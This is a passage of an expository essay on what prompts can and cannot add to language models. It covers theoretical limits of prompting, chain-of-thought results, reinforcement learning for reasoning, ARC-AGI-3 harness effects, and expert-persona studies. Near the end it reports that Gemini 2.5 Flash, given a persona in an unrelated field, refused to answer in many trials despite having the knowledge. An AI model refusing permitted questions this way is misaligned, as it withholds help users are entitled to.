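Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, obtained a much lower one. For a function in eight dimensions that changes at a limited rate, halving the average error takes roughly 1,024 times as many prompt vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average error is easier to control than the largest error. Their transformer has random weights and no training. They calculate each soft-prompt vector from the weights so that it encodes one sample of the target function, including the correct output at that point. This may help explain how Genewein and colleagues could get useful coin forecasts from an untrained transformer with soft prompts.

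Random weights contain no information about the target function, so all of it must come from the prompt. Whoever constructs the prompt must already know the function's values, or at least have samples of them. Likewise, someone has to write Qiu and colleagues' programs.

### Which model the theorems are about

The order of the claims in these theorems matters. Qiu and colleagues proved that

there is a model such that, for every task, some prompt makes that model do the task.

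A clinician with access to one particular model would need to know that

for every task, some prompt makes this model do the task.

The second statement does not follow from the first. Even if some pianist can play any piece from a score, the pianist at a particular wedding may not be able to.

Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer's weights to make it execute instructions. They also assumed exact arithmetic and "hard" attention, which goes entirely to the positions with the highest score. Petrov's transformers are also constructed rather than trained, and the thesis leaves open whether training on internet text produces a model with the same property. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) contains another result of this type, for an eight-layer transformer with a specially chosen function in its first layer. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu,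 Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires only one attention layer with one head, but uses soft prompts.

### Universal computation in existing models

Two experiments come closer to the clinician's situation because they used models that companies had already trained. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) used a version of Meta's Llama 4.

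Both experiments rely on a Lag system, a simple computer that works on a string of symbols. It reads the first few symbols, looks up the matching rule, adds the result to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. With the right set of rules, a Lag system can run any program. Lewandowski and colleagues used a set of 1,857 rules, nearly all of which read two symbols and add one.

An automated search revised Llama's system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every input) in response to the model's mistakes until Llama applied all 1,857 rules correctly. At each step, the model reads only this prompt and the next two symbols, and it always picks the most probable token, so checking every rule once is enough to establish how it will behave in a computation of any length. Gemini passed a similar test with 2,027 rules.

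Lewandowski and colleagues infer that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, so a failure to get that behaviour can in principle be blamed on the prompt. If they are right, every reasoning failure is an elicitation failure, and the argument's third premise, that many failures are baseline deficits, is wrong about reasoning.

However, they also show that networks with random weights are universal in the same sense. They trained a codebook for these networks that translates between the symbols of the Lag system and the network's inputs and outputs. A random network cannot follow an English sentence and has no medical knowledge. If even this network counts as having every ability, a clinician cannot use that standard to judge whether a model is useful. Lewandowski and colleagues say that training improves "programmability", or how easily a user can find a prompt that works. The argument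 against prompting is about abilities that users can reach with prompts they could plausibly write.

To diagnose headaches with Llama in this way, someone would have to write a complete diagnostic program, including all the medical facts it needs, and translate it into the symbols of the Lag system. The model would only look up rules and would not use anything it had learned about headaches.

### A task that defeats one layer

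Other theorists start from fixed weights and look for tasks that no prompt can make the model do. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) found one with two examples. Each input has two tokens, and the second is the same in both examples. At that shared token, the model has to give different outputs in the two examples. For any one-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, they can choose the examples so that no prompt of any length produces both outputs.

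The explanation uses the formula from the previous section, in which a prefix pulls the output of an attention layer towards a vector v. At each position, v depends only on the prefix and the token there. The shared token therefore gives the same v in both examples, and only the strength of the pull can differ.

Suppose two outputs are points on a plane, and the prompt has to move the first from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Each point moves in a straight line towards v, so v would have to lie on both the horizontal line at height 0 and the one at height 1, which is impossible. A longer prompt can change where v is, but it can't make both moves because the two points still move towards the same v.

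Wang and colleagues assume that the attention matrices have full rank, which roughly means they discard no information, and that the feed-forward step does not merge too wide a range of inputs into one output. Petrov's universal attention head does not meet the first condition because most entries in its matrices are zero, so the two results can both be true.

In experiments with small one-layer networks, the error stopped falling once the soft prompt reached a certain length. Changing the feed-forward weights, fully or with LoRA, reduced the error almost to zero. Because hard prompts can do no more than soft ones, the limit applies to them too.

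The proof does not extend to ordinary deep models. Wang and colleagues prove a limit for models with several layers, but they assume that each layer changes its input only slightly, which also requires the prompt vectors to stay small. When they trained soft prompts for LLaMA 7B, the vectors kept growing until the training error levelled off, so the limit may not apply to soft prompts used in practice.

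### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues study hard prompts for transformers of any depth. They consider only prompts of polynomial length, which here means at most

c × (length of the longest answer)^d

for some constants c and d. Longer prompts would be impractical. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can reach a required accuracy on every possible set of answers with prompts of this kind.

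They see no conflict with Qiu and colleagues, who used a specially constructed transformer. Its hard attention can pick out a single token from a context of any length. Ordinary attention tends to spread more thinly as the context grows, and the limits for short and long prompts both depend on this spreading.

If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its average effect on the probability of each answer token becomes very small. A 50-token prompt is a tiny part of the context after thousands of answer tokens. Yu and colleagues conclude that a short prompt does little for a long task that the model cannot already do.

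This conclusion needs some care because their measure scores each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. The instruction "Answer in French" may directly affect only the first few words, after which the French text itself makes more French likely. Its average effect per token would then be small, even though it determines the whole answer. The theorem therefore does not show that short prompts are unimportant, and it fits well with the idea that they select among things the model can already do.

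If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer together, the question may stop affecting the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently long prompt produces a given answer to one question, it will produce that answer almost as readily for any other question of the same length with the same last token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The length required depends on the model, and the theorem doesn't specify it for any commercial model. ChatGPT-4o answered cardiology questions better with a guideline to consult, so adding a lot of text does not necessarily make the question irrelevant.

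Yu and colleagues prove that prompts proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems, but their proof covers only certain transformers and tasks.

### Why no quick method finds the best prompt

Even if a good prompt exists, finding it may be very difficult. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best hard prompt of polynomial length is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

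The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. For any such puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly. This holds even if the task is a single question with a single answer.

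Trying every prompt is practical only when prompts are very short. Genewein and colleagues could test all 64 prompts of six coin flips, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. NP-hardness, however, concerns only the worst case. If 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, then no fast method can always find a good prompt for every transformer, but a good prompt for a particular clinical model may still be easy to find.

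A prompt that does well on known examples may do badly on new ones. Yu and colleagues give a formula for how many examples are enough to guarantee similar performance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and prompts of up to 50 tokens, about 477,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure that the success rates on known and new examples differ by no more than ten percentage points. The guarantee covers every possible prompt and every distribution of questions, so many fewer may be enough in practice. They also prove that the number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

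### How much information a prompt can carry

A simpler limit applies to every model, including the specially built ones. Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 yes/no questions about facts it does not know, with the same prompt before each question. The answers are as unpredictable as coin flips, and there are 2^1,000 possible answer keys.

If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one set of 1,000 answers. For every answer key to be reachable, there must be at least as many prompts as keys. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^L prompts of L tokens, so

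100,000^L ≥ 2^1,000,

L ≥ 1,000 / log₂(100,000) ≈ 1,000 / 16.6 ≈ 60.2.

The prompt therefore needs at least 61 tokens. Each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, and each unknown yes/no fact takes one bit. Guaranteeing at least 900 correct answers for any answer key still takes at least 32 tokens. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of counting to show that prompts much shorter than an answer cannot produce every possible answer.

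Sixty-one tokens would be enough only if the model could decode a perfectly compressed message. In plain English, at perhaps ten tokens per fact, the prompt would need about 10,000. But real medical facts are more predictable than coin flips. A model that has learned how a drug works may correctly predict several of its side effects, and such facts take less than one bit each to specify.

However long a prompt is, it has to contain information about the missing facts. "You are an expert neurologist" is about five tokens long and can carry some 83 bits, but none of them are about the answers. With this prompt or a much longer exhortation, the model would still be expected to get about 500 of the 1,000 questions right. Asking for intermediate steps would not help with these questions either, because the model would be working from the same weights and context.

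An automatic search that tests prompts against known answers is a partial exception, because the prompt it selects can contain some information from those answers, even if it looks like an ordinary instruction.

Soft prompts can hold much more information than prompts made of words. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. This is one reason soft prompts have been proved capable of much more than word prompts. But a model may not be able to use all of this capacity. Wang and colleagues prove that for any one-layer transformer, some sets of n examples require at least n soft-prompt vectors, provided n is smaller than the number of dimensions.

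### The version of the premise that survives

All of these results are consistent with the claim that a prompt can add to a given model only the information the prompt contains, and that the model can use that information only through operations its weights already carry out reliably. The broader claim that a prompt can only select among existing skills and knowledge is too strong.

For missing medical facts, this version is nearly as restrictive as the original, since the prompt has to contain the facts.

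It is much less restrictive for reasoning. Tong and colleagues' analysis of plans suggests that a prompt can supply a method if the model already performs each step well. A model may also reach new conclusions from facts it already has, since this requires computation but no further information. Qiu and colleagues' transformer is the extreme case because it has a few basic operations and never gets them wrong. A trained language model can perform far more operations but makes mistakes, and no theorem establishes how long a procedure it can follow before those mistakes spoil the result.

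## Whether prompts can repair weak reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, is the best evidence that a prompt can improve weak reasoning. In 2022, it roughly tripled the largest language models' scores on arithmetic problems without changing their weights. Developers have since trained models to write these steps without being asked, and asking for them now adds little.

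### What step-by-step prompts achieved

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight examples before each question. Examples in the ordinary version gave only a question and its answer, while those in the chain-of-thought version also showed the reasoning in between. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

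| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion weights | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 15.6% | 46.9% |

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the score of a version of GPT-3 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set. "Let's think about this logically" worked almost as well there (74.5%), but "Don't think. Just feel." barely changed the score (18.8%), and "Abrakadabra!" lowered it to 15.5%.

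None of these sentences contains any arithmetic, so the skill must have come from the weights. Scores on the plain questions were low largely because those questions did not elicit that skill.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a written procedure would work on problems longer than the examples. They asked the largest PaLM model to join the last letters of the words in a name, and every example used a two-word name. When the examples included written steps, the model was right 99.4% of the time on two words, 94.8% on three and 63.0% on four. Without the steps, it scored 7.6% on two words and 0% on four. The prompt brought out a procedure that worked on longer names, but mistakes accumulated quickly as the number of steps grew.

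### Why small models gained little

A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token. A network with 40 layers can perform at most 40 sequential rounds of attention and feed-forward processing before producing each token. Some problems need more sequential operations than that. Writing out 100 tokens of intermediate steps allows up to 4,000 sequential rounds, because each token becomes input for the next.

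*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that an idealised transformer that can write a polynomial number of steps before answering can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer that must answer at once can solve only a class of problems that most theorists believe is much smaller. Like other proofs of this kind, the result concerns what a transformer can do with some choice of weights.

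Extra tokens alone do not help a model that has not learned to use them. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% when the examples included written reasoning steps. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. The improvement therefore came from the content of the steps, which had to be written early enough for the answer to depend on it.

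The steps a model writes have to be right. If a solution takes eight steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability p^8, which is 85% if p is 0.98 and 17% if p is 0.80. This is a simplification, since real models can sometimes recover from a mistake, but it explains why the same prompt tripled the score of the largest PaLM model and slightly lowered that of the smallest. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, so asking such a model for steps gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

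### Tasks that gained little

Most of the gains from chain-of-thought prompting came from mathematics and symbol manipulation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. In the pooled results, chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without it.

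Sprague and colleagues found the same division within a single examination, MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, several of them medical. About 95% of the gain from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. A clinician could therefore have expected more help with calculating a dose than with recognising a rash. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and a conventional program did that part better.

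Prompting a model to reason before answering made results worse on some tasks. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's social judgements with people's. When the prompt included "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it only after the score. A firmer instruction made it give its reasons first, but the correlation with human judgements was 0.15 lower than without reasoning.

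*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports that prompting GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model to write out their reasoning steps brought no overall gain on abstract puzzles. GPT-3.5 improved on two of the tests, but all three models did worse on a multiple-choice version of Raven's matrices, a pattern test. The researchers inferred that prompt quality mattered little and that the models lacked the ability to reason faithfully. They based this on one change of prompt, which is weak evidence that the models lack that ability.

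These studies mostly tested models that predate reasoning models, and the division between mathematics and other tasks has since become less sharp. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* showed that intermediate steps can help reasoning models recall stored facts, a task without equations.

### Asking a model to check its own work

Asking a model to find mistakes in its written reasoning can lower its accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, then prompting them to review the answer for problems and answer again. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and GPT-3.5's score on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

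Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues traced some of that success to researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but a clinician seeing a new patient doesn't have the correct answer to check against.

A prompt such as "Review your answer and find any problems" gives the model no information about whether its answer is wrong. The model has to judge that with the same weights that produced the answer, and the prompt may suggest that there is a mistake.

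Training can improve this judgement. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at competition mathematics problems. Before the training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The 2023 result therefore applies to the models tested then and may not hold for later ones. Many current systems also receive outside feedback, for example when they run a program they have written and it fails.

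### How training took over the step-by-step prompt

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early way to train a model to reason. The model writes solutions to problems with known answers. The researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the process.

Reinforcement learning extends this idea by also learning from failures. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used a method called group relative policy optimisation for its reasoning model R1. For each problem, the current model writes a group of solutions. A program gives each one a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a solution is

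(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then raises the probability of a solution's tokens if the solution's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

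The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a version trained this way without any example solutions. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck earlier steps. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering but no guidance on how to reason.

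Small models benefited too. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on solutions written by R1, and it solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for the far larger GPT-4o. In 2022, no step-by-step prompt could have done that for a model of this size. The improvement came from changing the model's weights, as would be expected if prompts cannot supply a missing ability.

Asking a model to write out its steps should make little difference if it already does so by default. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested this in *Prompting Science Report 2: The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They prompted models to answer directly in one condition and to think step by step in another, and asked each of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry 25 times per condition.

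| Model | Change in average score with "think step by step" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3 |

Asking for written steps made ordinary models take 35–600% longer to respond, or about 5 to 15 seconds, and reasoning models 20–80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds. Part of the measured benefit for ordinary models came from comparing this request with a prompt that demands a direct answer, which suppresses steps that many of these models would have written anyway. The gain was smaller over a prompt that gave no instruction about steps. Writing steps also made some models less consistent, so that they occasionally missed questions they had answered correctly every time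 without them.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the trend in training gives little reason to expect that the request has become useful again. Users of the newest models still have to explain what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what its user meant, and says it is most useful to people who know how to "extract the intelligence".

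### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it could create abilities that no prompt would have brought out. It could also make the model use its existing abilities more often. To tell which happens, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, over many attempts at the same problem.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Suppose researchers sample n solutions and c of them are correct. Then

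pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen solutions are wrong. With 5 correct solutions out of 100, pass@1 is 5%. For ten attempts, the chance that all are wrong is 0.584, so pass@10 is about 42%. For 50 attempts it is 97%. A model that looks hopeless on a single attempt may therefore solve the problem almost every time if somebody samples enough answers and can recognise the right one.

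*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up as k increased and often overtook them. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 samples per problem, both versions solved 19 problems, only the base model solved 4, only the trained model solved none, and neither solved 7.

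Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made certain solutions more likely but did not add new ones, and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Other experiments support the view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from drawing out abilities the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded solutions at random, and a Qwen model still gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families showed no such gain. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the Qwen model's gain must have come from habits it already had. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025)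 left a base model's weights unchanged and used extra computation to favour solutions to which the model assigned a high overall probability. This raised its score on the same test from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning.

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, but with so many attempts a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a solution only if its steps were also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME even when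 k, the number of attempts, was large. However, Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand and found that a base model reached the answer by valid steps at least once on 24 of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that it occasionally solved.

Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that its base model failed regardless of the number of samples. The improvement was smallest where the base model was already strong.

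In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account of what reinforcement learning adds. They first taught a model invented operations on text strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. Afterwards, the model could combine more than two, which it had never practised. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The result resembles that of Petrov and colleagues, who used a prefix to make a network sort digits and add one to each, except that here the training taught a general ability to combine operations.

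The order of the problems might matter because of how advantages are calculated. A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so a very hard problem is useless at the start of training. Practice on easier problems may raise the model's success rate on the hard one from practically zero to one in a hundred, and the hard problem then begins to produce a signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) responds to the question in Yue and colleagues' title and argues for the opposite answer when training moves from easier problems to harder ones.

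The two sides are probably describing different kinds of training. Brief reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, whereas long and varied training can combine existing skills into new procedures. Most of the public experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion weights, while the leading laboratories train far larger models for much longer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. It is hard to believe that a thousand samples from a base model would have contained that proof, though a mathematician's guidance and a long working context presumably also contributed.

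### What repeated attempts reveal about a deficit

A few correct solutions with sound steps show that a model has at least some ability at a task. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, a better prompt, more sampling or reinforcement learning could build on those successes.

Failure is harder to interpret. A model with a 3% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures cannot rule out that rate. All the samples also come from one prompt, and a different prompt might do better, as happened with the car-wash puzzle.

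On multiple-choice exams, which are common in medical testing, pass@k quickly becomes useless as k grows. Random guessing among four options finds the right one within ten attempts 94% of the time. Even on open questions, a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce almost any proof or diagnosis. The same problem arises with the prompts that make a random network compute anything. The term "baseline deficit" is therefore useful only relative to a realistic number of attempts and prompts.

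A clinician usually sees one answer and needs a way to tell whether it is right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many solutions and taking a majority vote. With 40 samples, this raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A vote helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so a right answer that appears in 5 of 100 samples will usually lose.

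### ARC-AGI-3 and the memory of earlier steps

ARC-AGI-3, a current test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, consists of simple games without instructions. At each turn the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

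Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score of a frontier model was 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. Faisal reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

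The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls what the model reads at each turn and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses a standard harness that lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which summarises a long history to fit in the context.

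OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

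Neither setting changes the weights or tells the model anything about the games. The extra material in the context is the model's own earlier work. The gain is therefore the same kind that chain-of-thought prompting produces, in which later steps build on earlier ones. It also shows how much worse a capable model can perform when its software discards those earlier steps.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

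| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning generally helped on the standard harness, perhaps because the model could reconstruct at each turn what it had lost, but effort hardly mattered on the adapted one. The most surprising result is the 61.5-point gain in the top row, where effort was set to "none". If the model does no private reasoning at that level, there was none to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from the way the harness kept the history. This is an inference, because neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports separate scores for the two settings.

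Between March's best model and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score on the standard harness rose from 0.51% by about 70 points. The adapted harness then added about 30, bringing it to 100%. If the standard harness stayed much the same, roughly 70% of the improvement came from the better model and 30% from the adapted harness. The same two settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and left it well short of 100%, so they could not have replaced the better model.

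These shares depend on which setups are compared. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what it has observed and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same weights had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, so most of the original failure on these games was not a baseline deficit. The Schema score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. Schema also supplies a method of investigation that people designed, which the other two setups do not.

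Such methods may not carry over to new problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the test, accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

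The same problem can distort comparisons between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8%, and that ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. But the official test may have reached OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude, so some of the lead may have come from the setup. The weights still matter a great deal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, at only 2.82%.

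Open models can now learn the games from context too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. The model uses short bursts of actions to test guesses about a game, and records the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that it can reread. Its weights were not trained on the test games, but one selected submission switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many complementary design and training choices.

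A game shows within seconds that a guess is wrong, and the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments lacked this kind of outside feedback. The game's rules are also fixed, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the test is not as open-ended as the real world. A doctor cannot find the right treatment by trying twenty on a patient. The games also require almost no specialist knowledge, so the scores do not measure whether a model knows the medicine it would have to reason about.

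## Whether prompts can supply missing knowledge

In 2021 the American Heart Association stopped recommending the antibiotic clindamycin for preventing infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection that dental work can trigger. A language model's answer about clindamycin depends on whether the model learned of this change and can recall it.

| What the model has | Its answer about clindamycin | Prompt that can help |
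|---|---|---|
| It learned of the change and recalls it | Correct | A plain question is enough |
| It learned of the change but does not recall it reliably | Sometimes correct | Different wording, intermediate steps or a cue |
| It never learned of the change | Outdated, or a guess | Text that states the new recommendation |

*Accuracy of Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis in Dental Procedures* (Rewthamrongsris, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both correctly said in one answer that the guideline no longer recommends clindamycin, but recommended it in others.

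Unreliable recall may now be a more common problem than missing knowledge, at least for general facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many errors occurred because a model had stored a fact but failed to recall it. This happened most often with obscure facts and with reversed questions, such as asking which drug causes a side effect when the model learned which side effects the drug causes. But a patient's latest blood test will not be in public training data, and a guideline published last month is probably missing too.

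### Expert personas and factual accuracy

The persona "You are an experienced dentist" contains no facts about clindamycin, so it could only help a model recall facts it has already learned. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth of the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports, tested whether personas make answers more accurate. It used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

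One of their twelve prompts had no persona. Eight told the model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three made it a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese". The questions came from two difficult tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The GPQA Diamond questions were the same 198 science questions that the school had used to test step-by-step prompts. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65% on them. The 300 MMLU-Pro questions covered engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt.

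On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). This is probably a fluke or a quirk of that model. The study made dozens of comparisons, and 50 independent comparisons with no real effect would produce at least one result this strong about 22% of the time.

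On MMLU-Pro, expert personas brought no significant gain for five of the six models, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where all five expert personas tested helped modestly and the engineering expert added 8.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such benefit.

Personas lowered accuracy more readily than they raised it. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. An expert persona in the wrong field could do even more harm. When told it was an expert in an unrelated subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. Its weights had not changed, so the persona kept the model from using knowledge it had.

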